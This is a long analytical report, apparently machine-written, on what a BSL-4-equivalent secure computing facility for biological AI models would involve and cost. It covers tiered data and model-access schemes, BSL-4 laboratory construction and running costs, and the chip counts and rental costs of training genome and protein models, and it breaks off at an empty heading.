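# The cost and feasibility of a BSL-4 equivalent for biological AI models

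## What a BSL-4 tier for biological AI would consist of

Biosafety level 4 (BSL-4) is the highest class of laboratory containment. Scientists use it to handle dangerous pathogens, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, that often have no vaccine or treatment. A BSL-4 equivalent for biological AI models would be a comparably strict computing facility where vetted scientists could work with the models and data most useful for engineering such pathogens. No such facility appears to exist yet, but two groups of biosecurity researchers have published schemes of tiered access to biological data and models, and the strictest tiers include some of what the facility would need. The BSL-4 equivalent, called the "top tier" here, could be a fairly ordinary secure cloud platform or something closer to a guarded vault, and its price would vary accordingly.

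### Biological AI models and why a few of them cause concern

A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Its inputs and outputs are mostly amino acid sequences, DNA sequences, or three-dimensional structures. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 generates new proteins. Evo 2 generates DNA sequences and was trained on about nine trillion base pairs from all domains of life.

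*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Researchers also used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs were viable in the laboratory. Such work helps with vaccine design, drug discovery and basic biology, and most of it poses no special danger.

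Only a small set of biological AI models' potential abilities raises this concern. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues took the categories that policymakers already used for risky laboratory research and asked what an AI model would have to do to fall under each. They give priority to capabilities that could help someone create a transmissible agent that could cause a pandemic, such as predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily. When they wrote, in May 2025, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the listed capabilities, the design of viral variants that escape existing immunity. More than a year later, Chan and colleagues still knew of no published study in which an AI system designed a novel human pathogen and experiments confirmed it. A plausible genome is also far from being a dangerous organism,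 which must replicate in a host, spread and withstand the host's defences. The case for a top tier therefore rests more on what the models seem likely to become capable of than on what they have already done.

It also rests on a technical difference between chatbots and biological models. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal is hardly available as a safeguard in a protein or genome model, which works on sequences and has no representation of what the user intends. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that controls outside the model have to provide most of the protection. The most important control is over the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who holds them can run and alter the model where the developer can't monitor it.

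Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans from its training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, and another team later trained it further on data from 110 human-infecting viruses. The altered model gained a modest ability to identify variants of SARS-CoV-2 that evade immunity. To achieve this, the team needed only the model's weights and the missing data, and each of the two published schemes aims to control one of these.

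### The four biosafety levels

US laboratories take their biosafety levels from a manual first issued in 1984. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) offer the current version, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, as advice, not regulation. Its core principle is a risk assessment of each protocol. An older edition, CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, lists the levels in ascending order of the protection they give to staff, the environment and the community.

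BSL-1 is for well-characterised microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults. BSL-2 is for agents of moderate hazard, such as the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and adds restricted entry and enclosed cabinets for work that might produce droplets. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and requires a building in which air flows from the corridor into the laboratory.

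BSL-4 adds complete isolation of the worker from the agent. Boston University's *Biosafety Levels* calls the two ways of achieving this the cabinet laboratory and the suit laboratory. In a cabinet laboratory, all handling takes place inside a Class III cabinet, a gas-tight box with gloves built into its wall. In a suit laboratory, people wear full-body suits with their own air supply, which keeps the pressure inside higher than outside so that any tear leaks air outward. The laboratory is generally a separate building or a completely isolated zone with specialised ventilation, according to Florida State University's *BSL 4*. Air is never recirculated, and it passes through one high-efficiency filter on the way in and two on the way out. The filters need recertifying every year. Staff must decontaminate all solid waste and liquid effluent before it leaves the laboratory.

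Everyone who enters a BSL-4 laboratory also needs specific training in extremely hazardous agents, and the laboratory supervisor controls access. As a precaution, an agent closely related to a known BSL-4 agent stays at BSL-4 until there are enough data to decide which level it belongs at.

A BSL-4 tier for AI would share two features with a BSL-4 laboratory: it would isolate the material from the outside world and treat everything that leaves. Much of the laboratory's other protection has no counterpart in computing, because it exists to keep staff from being infected and model weights cannot infect the people who use them. Containment is harder for a model in one respect. A virus has to be grown, stored cold and transported, whereas a copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and nobody can recall it.

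### The Biosecurity Data Levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls on pathogen data. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) sort the data by how much each kind could add to dangerous capabilities if someone trained a model on it. The tiers and their proposed controls follow. Each tier from BDL-2 up keeps the controls of the tier below it.

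| Tier | Data | Access | Security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not named below | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access | Audit logs, anomaly detection, download limits, risk scoring, intent logging |
| BDL-2 | Data on host range, crossover between species, environmental stability and evasion of diagnostics, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, anomaly detection across institutions, watermarking |
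| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to medical countermeasures, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the use | A trusted research environment with confidential computing, behavioural biometrics, honeytokens and real-time risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread better, harm more or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening | A trusted research environment with provenance recording, facial recognition and federated learning across institutions |

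Confidential computing runs a calculation inside a protected part of the hardware, so even the system's administrators cannot see the data. Behavioural biometrics identify people by how they type and move the cursor. Honeytokens are fake records that no honest user has a reason to open. Federated learning lets several institutions train a shared model, in this case one that detects misuse, without pooling their raw data. Bloomfield and colleagues do not explain what the pre-screening at BDL-4 involves.

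The authors state that the BDL tiers are related to biosafety levels only in name, and that data at a given BDL level do not correspond to experiments at the same BSL level. BDL-4 is therefore not a specification for a BSL-4 equivalent, although it is the closest thing to one for data.

A trusted research environment (TRE), the main addition at BDL-3, is a secure platform where approved researchers run their code on the data and can take out only results that have been checked. Health researchers have used such platforms for years, including OpenSAFELY in England and the N3C enclave for COVID-19 records in the United States. To hold pathogen data for AI training, a TRE would need isolated virtual machines, no inbound internet connection, control over which software users install, and secure access to the specialised chips that train models. It would also bar users from exporting the raw weights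 of any model trained on highly hazardous data. Output checks would cover dangerous sequences and protocols as well as the private information that outputs from health platforms are already checked for.

An institution could certainly buy the core of a TRE today, since such platforms already run, but they are used for statistical work on patient records and not for large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues think large training runs may need a special computing cluster or a partnership with a large cloud company. Some of the refinements are less mature. The authors describe using confidential computing to keep data durably hidden during research as an unsolved problem and perhaps an impossible one, and behavioural biometrics need months of tracking for each user before they work. A costing can include the secure platform with some confidence, but a costing of every item in the BDL-4 row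 would partly be an estimate of research and development costs.

The amount of data and the number of users are also uncertain. More than 100 researchers endorsed the principle of data controls at the fiftieth anniversary of the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, but they did not endorse these five tiers. The scheme covers only new data, not what is already public. It assumes that functional data, which link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour, matter most for dangerous capabilities. Yet some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and the authors accept that they would have to revise the tiers if models generalised well from sequences. The stricter tiers might then have to cover far more data and far more scientists.

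The National Academies (2025), in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, judged that restricting large swaths of data would be impractical and more likely to hinder research. The BDL proposal largely avoids this objection by leaving the vast majority of biological data at BDL-0. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, told Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to the rest, and that she objected to anonymous downloads that nobody can trace.

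### The NTI framework

The other scheme controls the models. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes it, and was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, after interviews with developers and biosecurity experts. The scheme sorts models into four risk levels. Level 1, "very low", includes a model that predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules. Level 2, "low", includes a broad foundation model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated by experiment. The example for level 3, "medium", is a model that redesigns a harmless virus used in gene therapy so that it escapes existing immunity. Level 4, "high", is for models such as one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave.

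Users must meet stricter requirements at each level. Anyone may have a level 1 model in full, including its code, data and weights. Level 2 users must be identifiable and belong to a relevant institution or group. Level 3 adds a stricter identity check, some evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community, and a reason to use the tool. At level 4, the user needs a specific project that requires the model, and the developer checks grant papers, institutional support or the word of a colleague. All these requirements drop by one level if the user can reach the model only through an application programming interface (API), which passes queries to the model on the host's servers and returns the answers.

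Even at the highest level of Carter and Butchello's framework, a vetted scientist with a suitable project may hold the full model. The licence should forbid passing it on. Carter and Butchello mention hosted systems that prevent downloads as an option developers could pursue, but do not require them. Companies that sell synthetic DNA apply stricter checks to their riskiest orders, often including a signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. The framework is more lenient because scientists need full access to reproduce a result, review it or build on it, and it treats those as legitimate grounds for access wherever possible.

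The NTI and BDL schemes fit together reasonably well. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, treats them as two layers of one defence, in which the data controls limit what models can learn and the NTI levels limit who can use the result. But combining them does not produce a BSL-4 equivalent. Nothing at BDL-4 requires a separate building, a computer without a network connection or the user's presence on site. Facial recognition and typing patterns are, if anything, ways to check users who are somewhere else. At NTI level 4, the weights may even leave the developer's premises. The cost of a top tier therefore depends on which controls it includes, and the published schemes specify only the less strict ones.

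### The monitored and the sealed version

Two specifications mark out the range. The monitored version is the cheaper. It takes the TRE that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, adds the project checks of NTI level 4, and removes the option of taking the model away. Vetted users work remotely on a locked-down, logged platform, under these controls:

- staff verify each user's identity, institution and project before granting access;
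- users log in with a hardware key and work on isolated virtual machines, with only approved software;
- the platform logs every job, and staff follow up unusual patterns of use;
- weights and raw data never leave the platform;
- a reviewer, with automated screening, checks every result before release.

The sealed version keeps the vetting, the logging and the output checks and adds physical isolation. No published scheme for biological AI sets out a list of this kind. It is a translation of BSL-4 practice into computing terms, and someone else might translate it differently:

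- the computers have no connection to any outside network;
- they stand in a guarded building or zone, and users travel there to work;
- the facility owns its hardware, since users reach a commercial cloud over a network;
- phones and storage devices stay outside;
- staff carry data and software in, and approved results out, on media that they inspect.

The sealed version guards against an intruder breaking in over the network and copying the weights, which the monitored version cannot rule out. It has less of an advantage against insiders, because a vetted scientist can memorize a short sequence and leave with it under either version.

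### What there is to pay for

The costs of both versions fall into four categories. The first is hardware and buildings, which covers chips, servers and storage and, for the sealed version, the guarded rooms with their power and cooling. The second is staff to run the machines, vet users, review outputs and guard the entrance. Engineering calculations can estimate much of the cost in these two categories.

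Researchers' time is harder to see because no facility records it in its accounts. It includes the time spent applying, waiting for approvals and for results to be checked, and, in the sealed version, travelling. Bloomfield and colleagues, who argue for guaranteed deadlines, note that the NIH committees that screen requests for human genetic data sometimes take months.

The last heading, research not done, covers projects that scientists abandon, never begin or finish too late to be useful. The University of Virginia commentator illustrates this in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic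 in March. The genome sequence alone would have been BDL-1 under the published definitions, but much of the functional work might have been BDL-3 or BDL-4. The BDL proposal calls for lifting restrictions during outbreaks, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide this before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. This thought experiment does not measure any delay, but it suggests that the losses could be concentrated in a few critical weeks, in which case an average over quiet years would understate them.

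Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for either version or announced a facility that meets the sealed specification, though a government or company could have built one without saying so. Bloomfield and colleagues call effective TREs expensive, especially when they need secure computing on the scale of AI training, and suggest that Congress pay for construction and that usage fees support operations. They give no figure, and neither do Carter and Butchello, whose interviewees expected high costs for computing, software and its maintenance, and user support. Some of the necessary resources may already be in place, however. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they could host even very large biological models on their existing computers, and that they had the lawyers, staff and vetting procedures to manage access.

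## What BSL-4 laboratories cost to build and run

The obvious guide to the price of a top tier is the price of the BSL-4 laboratories it imitates. Governments own most of these laboratories, so some of the costs are public. But the published price is usually for a whole building, and the BSL-4 part may be only a few rooms. Quoting that price as the price of BSL-4 containment could overstate it by a factor of a hundred.

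### How many laboratories there are

King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* has the best-documented count of BSL-4 laboratories. It lists 69 in 27 countries at the start of 2023, of which 51 were in operation, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The researchers included any laboratory that met the World Health Organization (WHO) criteria for maximum containment. They started from earlier lists, searched institutions' websites and the literature, contacted the laboratories and asked outside experts to review the result. Two years earlier, *Fifty-nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* (Lentzos and Koblentz, 2021) counted 59, also including planned laboratories.

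Other counts differ widely. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 110 laboratories in 34 countries, by Muluneh and colleagues, and a WHO count of 43. No comprehensive international registry exists.

The number of BSL-4 laboratories can be unclear even for a single country. The King's count lists two in India and plans for four more. But in January 2026 the home minister, Amit Shah, said that India had only one so far, according to PTI's *BSL-4 lab will end India's dependence on foreign countries*. He was laying the foundation stone of another at Gandhinagar in Gujarat. The King's figures are also more than three years old, and some of the planned laboratories have progressed since. The University of Saskatchewan has finished building its level 4 laboratories and expects regulators to certify them in 2027, as Global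 News' *Saskatoon’s VIDO expecting high containment lab certification next year* reported in June 2026. The King's count is still the safest to use, because it has a stated counting rule and separates working laboratories from planned ones.

Most BSL-4 laboratories are small. The King's researchers found floor areas for 46 of them. Of these, 22 were under 200 m², roughly the size of a singles tennis court, and only nine exceeded 1,000 m². The large buildings in news photographs are therefore not typical, although their prices are the best documented.

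### What they cost to build

The fullest cost record is for the laboratory at Geelong, Australia, which opened in 1985 and works mainly on animal diseases. It is run by CSIRO, the national science agency, and has been called the Australian Centre for Disease Preparedness since 2020. Greg Smith, who worked there, said in a talk summarised in the National Academies' *Biosecurity Challenges of the Global Expansion of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2012) that the laboratory cost A$200 million to build and would cost A$650–700 million to replace.

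Later figures cover parts of the same site. In 2020, the ministers Andrews and Hunt announced a A$220 million upgrade in *CSIRO upgrading world class facility to fight diseases like coronavirus*. CSIRO then sought approval for a new high-containment wing estimated to cost A$372.2 million before tax, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Public Works Committee to examine CSIRO’s proposed refit* (2025). Shah put the cost of the Gandhinagar laboratory at Rs 362 crore (3.62 billion rupees).

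| Project | Date of figure | Size | Quoted cost | Approximate cost in 2026 US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geelong, original building | 1985 | 15,000 m² of laboratory | A$200 million | $510 million |
| Geelong, replacement of that building | About 2012 | 15,000 m² of laboratory | A$650–700 million | $640–690 million |
| Geelong, upgrade | 2020 | Not stated | A$220 million | $190 million |
| Geelong, new wing | 2025 | 1,400 m² of high-containment laboratory | A$372 million | $260 million |
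| Gandhinagar, new laboratory | 2026 | Over 11,000 m² | Rs 362 crore | $40 million |

The figures in the last column use rounded inflation and exchange rates. Australian consumer prices are taken to have risen 2.6-fold from 1985 to 2012 and 1.4-fold from 2012 to 2026, including a 1.25-fold rise since 2020. The exchange rates are 70 US cents to the Australian dollar and 90 rupees to the US dollar, and figures from 2025 and 2026 are treated as current. A different exchange rate could easily change the results by a tenth. Consumer prices also seem to understate the cost of rebuilding. Consumer price inflation would have raised the original A$200 million to about A$520 million by 2012, but Smith's replacement estimate was a quarter to a third higher.

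Two sites are too few to give a typical price. Gandhinagar comes to about $3,700 per square metre, less than a tenth of the figure for replacing Geelong. Lower wages in India may explain some of the gap. Shah gave his figure at the start of construction, so it is a budget, and the final cost may be higher. It is also unclear whether all 11,000 m² is laboratory space and whether the budget includes equipment.

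The new wing at Geelong is better documented, but its cost per square metre is misleading. The figure is A$266,000 per square metre of laboratory, about four times that for replacing the original building, even after inflation. It divides the price of the whole wing by the floor area of the laboratory alone, and the laboratory is BSL-3, not BSL-4. The contractor's notice, BESIX Watpac's *CSIRO ACDP Part Life Refit Project*, describes five levels containing 1,400 m² of BSL-3 laboratory and all the services needed to support it.

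Geelong must keep working during renovation, which Smith told the workshop greatly increased the cost of construction. Under CSIRO's current plan, described in *Part Life Refit*, builders must add the new wing and scientists must move in before work on the second stage can begin. The Parliament of Australia's *Report 1/2026* (2026) recommended that the first stage go ahead, and the contractor expects to finish it in January 2029. If the upgrade announced in 2020 was an earlier version of this project, the first stage alone now costs about two-thirds more than the whole project was supposed to, or about a third more after inflation.

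### What they cost to run

Smith put Geelong's maintenance and running costs at A$6.8 million a year. The laboratory then had 60 full-time engineers and 10 microbiology security staff. It also had a perimeter fence, infrared cameras and doors that recorded everyone who tried to enter.

The A$6.8 million can hardly have covered the whole institution. Split among the 60 engineers alone, it comes to about A$113,000 each, with nothing left for electricity, guards or scientists. It more likely covered the building's technical upkeep, and perhaps not all of the engineers' pay.

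A comparison with other sites supports this reading. The British animal-health institute at Pirbright and the architects Merrick & Company surveyed eight sites, including Geelong, as described in Tradeline's *Benchmarking Operational Costs at Containment Facilities* (2012). Paul Langevin of Merrick adjusted the results for differences in currency, salaries, climate, energy prices and maintenance, and arrived at yearly operating costs of $29 per square foot for a BSL-2 laboratory, close to $90 for BSL-3 and $228 for BSL-4.

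These rates can be checked against Geelong's own figure. The site had 100 m² of BSL-4 laboratory and 2,900 m² of BSL-3. If the other 12,000 m² cost as much to run as BSL-2 space, the average is:

(100 × $228 + 2,900 × $90 + 12,000 × $29) ÷ 15,000 ≈ $42 per square foot

Over the whole 15,000 m², or about 161,000 square feet, that gives $6.8 million a year. The Australian and US dollars were close to parity at the time, so this almost exactly matches Smith's figure. The match is partly luck, since much of the remaining space may not have been BSL-2, and Geelong was one of the eight sites in the survey. Still, it suggests A$6.8 million was normal for the technical upkeep of such a building.

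Langevin's BSL-4 rate is about $3,500 per square metre a year, after adjusting for US inflation of about 45% since 2012. At that rate, upkeep for a 200 m² laboratory would cost about $700,000 a year, excluding the cost of employing scientists. This is probably too low for a small laboratory, which needs guards and duty engineers however few rooms it has.

Much of the expense is in moving and treating air. Langevin attributed 30–40% of the technical budget to utilities and ventilation, and thought that owners could save money by recirculating air, changing it less often and recovering its heat. Participants at the workshop that Smith addressed disagreed about recirculation. Several thought that the ban on returning filtered air from containment laboratories to other parts of a building reflected office workers' discomfort more than any real risk. Others replied that some filters are unreliable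 and that the practice was too dangerous. Langevin also argued that the industry had overbuilt containment for 20 years, except in rooms for large animals, where the room itself is the main barrier. He had long experience of the field, but the survey measured costs and could not test whether cheaper designs would be as safe.

As a laboratory ages, upkeep also comes to include replacing major systems. Geelong had just completed a A$25 million upgrade of its control and monitoring systems when Smith spoke, and it later needed new standby generators. The Parliament of Australia's *Australian Centre for Disease Preparedness—Electrical Infrastructure Replacement* warns that, under one of the options it compares, faults would accumulate until maintenance could no longer prevent the system from collapsing. A yearly running cost that leaves out such projects understates the cost of an old laboratory.

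More recent funding points to a much larger bill for the institution. Katy Gallagher's government release *$387 MILLION BOOST FOR THE CSIRO* announces a further A$38 million for Geelong, ongoing from 2030–31. Food & Drink Business' *CSIRO secures $387m but cuts proceed* describes this as a yearly sum for biosecurity operations. It is about four times the old running cost in today's prices, so a comparison based on A$6.8 million would leave out most of what the Australian government expects to spend on the site's work. The two sums cover different things, however, so the difference does not show that upkeep has quadrupled.

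### How much of Geelong is BSL-4

The 100 m² of BSL-4 laboratory at Geelong made up less than 1% of the 15,000 m². The site also had two BSL-4 animal rooms, one large enough for six horses, but Smith gave no floor area for them. BSL-4's share of the A$650–700 million replacement cost depends on how one divides that cost.

Dividing the building's cost by floor area assigns only A$4.3–4.7 million to the 100 m² of BSL-4 space. This is surely too low, because BSL-4 space needs far more air handling, waste treatment and supervision per square metre than ordinary laboratory space. One rough correction is to weight floor area by Langevin's operating costs, which puts BSL-4 at 3.6% of the building's cost, or A$23–25 million (about US$23–25 million in today's money). This assumes that construction costs rise with containment level in the same proportion as operating costs, which nobody seems to have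 shown.

The animal rooms could change this result considerably. When Smith spoke, Geelong wanted to add 127 m² of BSL-4 animal space. If the two existing rooms together were about that size, the BSL-4 share would rise to nearly 8%, or A$51–55 million.

The price of the whole Geelong building overstates the cost of its BSL-4 rooms, because most of the building serves other work, including the BSL-3 laboratories and a further 955 m² of BSL-3 animal space. The weighted figure of A$25 million is a fair guide to the cost of adding BSL-4 rooms to a site that already has the power supply, engineers, fence and guards they depend on. A new site would cost more, though how much more depends on its size.

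A top tier for AI raises the same question. A sealed computing room at a US national laboratory could share guards, power and vetting staff with other secure work, whereas a new facility would have to pay for all of them. Comparing one sealed room with the whole of Geelong would make the room look misleadingly cheap, so a fair comparison has to treat shared costs the same way on both sides.

### Local opposition and delay

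Some BSL-4 laboratories have cost money for years without doing the work they were built for. The National Academies listed four that community opposition had kept from operating at BSL-4 as of 2012: one at Boston University, one in the Toronto suburb of Etobicoke, and two in the Tokyo region, belonging to the research institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Infectious Diseases. The infectious-disease institute built its laboratory in the early 1980s and still couldn't use it at BSL-4 about three decades later, despite holding seminars for residents and setting up a safety committee with members from the local municipalities. Masayuki Saijo, who worked there, called the laboratory expensive to maintain. Japanese law was another obstacle because it restricts the import and possession of Ebola and similar viruses.

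There appears to be no published figure for the cost of these delays, but Geelong's prices indicate the scale. At 5% annual interest, leaving a building like Geelong completely idle would waste A$32–35 million a year in capital costs alone. Leaving only its BSL-4 laboratory idle would waste about A$1.2 million a year, using the weighted share. The Tokyo institute probably lost only the use of its BSL-4 laboratory, since its scientists went on developing diagnostic tests and evaluating vaccines at lower levels of containment. These figures exclude the value of research that was not done, which may have been greater than the capital costs.

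Australia built its Geelong laboratory to diagnose foot-and-mouth disease and produce vaccines against it. The laboratory opened, but as of 2012 opposition from farmers and ranchers had kept the virus out of the building. Residents may not keep cloven-hoofed animals within 5 km of the laboratory, and its staff may not live on farms.

Many participants in the workshop believed that perceived risks drove opposition more than real ones did. Most of them ran or worked in such laboratories, so their judgement is not neutral. Residents also have some reason for concern. The King's researchers found that 46 of the 62 laboratories with known locations were in urban areas, where an escape could do more harm. One participant advised that an organisation's leaders meet the community before settling the plans or spending the money.

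An AI tier might avoid most of this expense, since residents would have less reason to fight a site that could not infect them. Certification could still delay it, as it has in Saskatchewan, where the new level 4 laboratories are finished but unused. The university's level 3 laboratories have also stopped research while engineers test every door, seal and filter, which happens every ten years. A budget for either kind of facility needs to cover periods when it cannot operate.

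### Who pays

Taxpayers fund most BSL-4 laboratories. Of the 66 whose owners the King's researchers could identify, 41 were government public health laboratories and 13 were primarily defence laboratories. Universities owned ten, and two were privately owned.

User fees can help cover the running costs. No public list of BSL-4 charges appears to exist, but Kansas State University publishes what its own scientists pay for BSL-3 space. The Biosecurity Research Institute's *Schedule of Charges* lists a 200-square-foot laboratory at $162 a day and the largest, which is 820 square feet, at $665. A room for large animals is $689 a day, plus $9,653 for setup and cleaning, so a 30-day experiment costs about $30,300. The prices date from 2023 and include routine support, such as help with procedures and approvals. Anyone who cancels with less than three weeks' notice may owe up to half the cost of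 the project.

These laboratories would bring in roughly $240–300 per square foot a year in fees if they were occupied every day. Langevin's running cost for BSL-3 was about $120 per square foot a year in 2023 prices, so the rooms would need to be in use for 40–50% of the year to cover it. That seems achievable, although the fees also have to pay for the support staff. The fees could not pay for an expensive building as well. At the price of Geelong's new wing, interest at 5% would come to about $860 per square foot a year, around three times the fee income from a fully occupied room. If BSL-4 fees scaled with running costs, the 200-square-foot room would cost about $410 a day, but this is an extrapolation and no institution is known to charge it.

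Geelong has government, academic and commercial clients, but public money still pays for its major works. The government has agreed to fund the second stage of the refit. The Department of Education's *Australian Centre for Disease Preparedness (ACDP) project* (2023) also lists a federal research-infrastructure grant of almost A$13 million from July 2023 to December 2028, or about A$2.4 million a year. The CSIRO Staff Association's *Infrastructure overhaul and funding boost for CSIRO biosecurity research* (2020) reported that some of the money for the 2020 upgrade was to come from the one-off sale of a research farm outside Canberra.

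That pressure has continued since the refit. Food & Drink Business reported that CSIRO told a parliamentary inquiry it needed another A$80–125 million a year for a decade to keep its infrastructure safe and fit for purpose, including for its disease-preparedness work. The agency had received an extra A$278 million in a mid-year budget, but its chief said this would not save any of the jobs it planned to cut.

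## Hardware and buildings: an engineering estimate

BSL-4 laboratories have patchy public budgets and accounts, but there are none for an equivalent tier for biological AI. An estimate of its capital cost therefore has to start from the number of chips the work needs, their price, and the added cost of isolation.

The estimate covers three sizes of facility. In the smallest, scientists run existing biological models and train them further on new data. The medium-sized facility hosts a frontier general-purpose model, one of the most capable chatbots, for sensitive biological work. In the largest, scientists train a genome model such as Evo 2 from scratch. The estimate excludes running costs such as staff and electricity.

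### How many chips a training run needs

Training a model consists of a vast number of simple arithmetic operations, which developers run on specialised chips called GPUs (graphics processing units). The number of chips depends on the amount of arithmetic and the time allowed:

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × efficiency × seconds)

Efficiency is the share of a chip's nominal speed that the program achieves in practice. Much of the rest goes on waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a model needs 2×10²⁴ operations and the developer allows 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip has a nominal speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 35% efficiency:

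2×10²⁴ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.78×10⁶) ≈ 735 chips

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (learned number) per token (unit of training data), according to a rule of thumb that *C3P* (2026) applies to several genome models. The larger version of Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA base. The rule gives 2.25×10²⁴ operations for this model, and *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) reports the same figure. With the same efficiency and deadline, training the model would take 827 chips.

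The actual run seems to have been much less efficient. NVIDIA reports that the run used 2,048 H100s, which would have finished in about 36 days at 35% efficiency. But Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025) says training took several months. If that means three months of continuous training, efficiency was 14%. Interruptions and trial runs could explain part of the gap. The published estimate also omits the extra arithmetic that long DNA sequences need.

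*Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation* reports that Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2, trained for two weeks on 64 GPUs and another two on 128, or about 64,500 chip-hours. H100s at 35% efficiency would have needed only 10,000. Slower chips may explain part of the gap, but this evidence also suggests that 35% is optimistic for a team building a new kind of model. The central estimate is therefore 1,024 chips, enough to train Evo 2 in 90 days at 28% efficiency.

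### What it costs to train a biological model

Renting an H100 cost $2.82 an hour on 10 October 2026, according to an index that IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025) quotes in its latest revision. Multiplying that price by the chip-hours gives the cost of training each of these models again today:

| Model | Operations | Cost at 35% efficiency | Cost at 14% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
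| RoseTTAFold (protein structure) | 3.7×10²⁰ at most | $830 | $2,100 |
| Evo 1 (genomes) | 1.26×10²² | $28,000 | $70,000 |
| xTrimo (proteins) | 6×10²³ | $1.3 million | $3.4 million |
| ESM3 (proteins) | 1.07×10²⁴ | $2.4 million | $6.0 million |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2.25×10²⁴ | $5.0 million | $12.6 million |

Each figure is for one successful run. A developer also pays for experiments and failed attempts, which could easily cost as much again.

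Estimates of training costs go out of date quickly. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of training RoseTTAFold at about $10,000, based on four weeks on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip, at Google's rental price of $1,267 per chip per month. The same computation on H100s now costs roughly a tenth to a fifth as much. A small model may not use an H100's full capacity, so the actual cost could be somewhat higher, but almost any laboratory could still afford it.

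Most specialised models, which predict one property such as structure, are closer in training computation to RoseTTAFold than to Evo 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much training computation as the largest specialised models. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's training computation at about 150 times AlphaFold's, which implies that training AlphaFold would cost $34,000–84,000 at today's rental price. A top-tier facility would not need a large cluster for models of this size, and keeping them inside the facility would be difficult because outsiders can afford to train their own.

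Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year (range 2.0 to 6.0). Two years of growth at that rate would produce a model needing about 14 times as much computation as Evo 2. A cluster built to train Evo 2 in 90 days would take more than three years to train that model. The training facility's funders should therefore expect to enlarge it or accept that its users will fall behind.

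### Running and adapting existing models

Scientists who only want to use a model need far fewer chips. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* used a single rented H100 to run the smaller Evo 2, which has about seven billion parameters. The larger version's weights take up 80.7 gigabytes, according to the file listing at Arc Institute's *evo2_40b_base*. That is slightly more than the memory of one H100, but it fits on an H200, a later chip with 141 gigabytes of memory.

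Long inputs need more memory. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even the smaller Evo 2 needs at least eight H100s to process a million bases at once. A standard server holds eight of these chips, so one machine can handle an input of that length.

Adapting a model takes little computing. Training the larger Evo 2 on another billion bases would require 2.4×10²⁰ operations, or about a day on one eight-chip server at 35% efficiency. Training on very long stretches of DNA is the exception. NVIDIA's *Evo2 Recipe* describes small training runs on sequences of two million bases that used 512 H100s. Doing that in the top tier would require half of the 1,024-chip training cluster.

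Nvidia publishes no list prices for these chips, so the prices here come from resellers and market guides. In August 2026, eight-chip servers cost $250,000–320,000 with H100s, $320,000–420,000 with H200s and $400,000–500,000 with the newer B200s, according to guides cited by IntuitionLabs. ThePricer found an H200 server listed at $318,117, just below the H200 range. The central estimate for the smallest facility is four H200 servers, which would cost about $1.5 million and should let several scientists work at once.

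### Hosting a frontier general-purpose model

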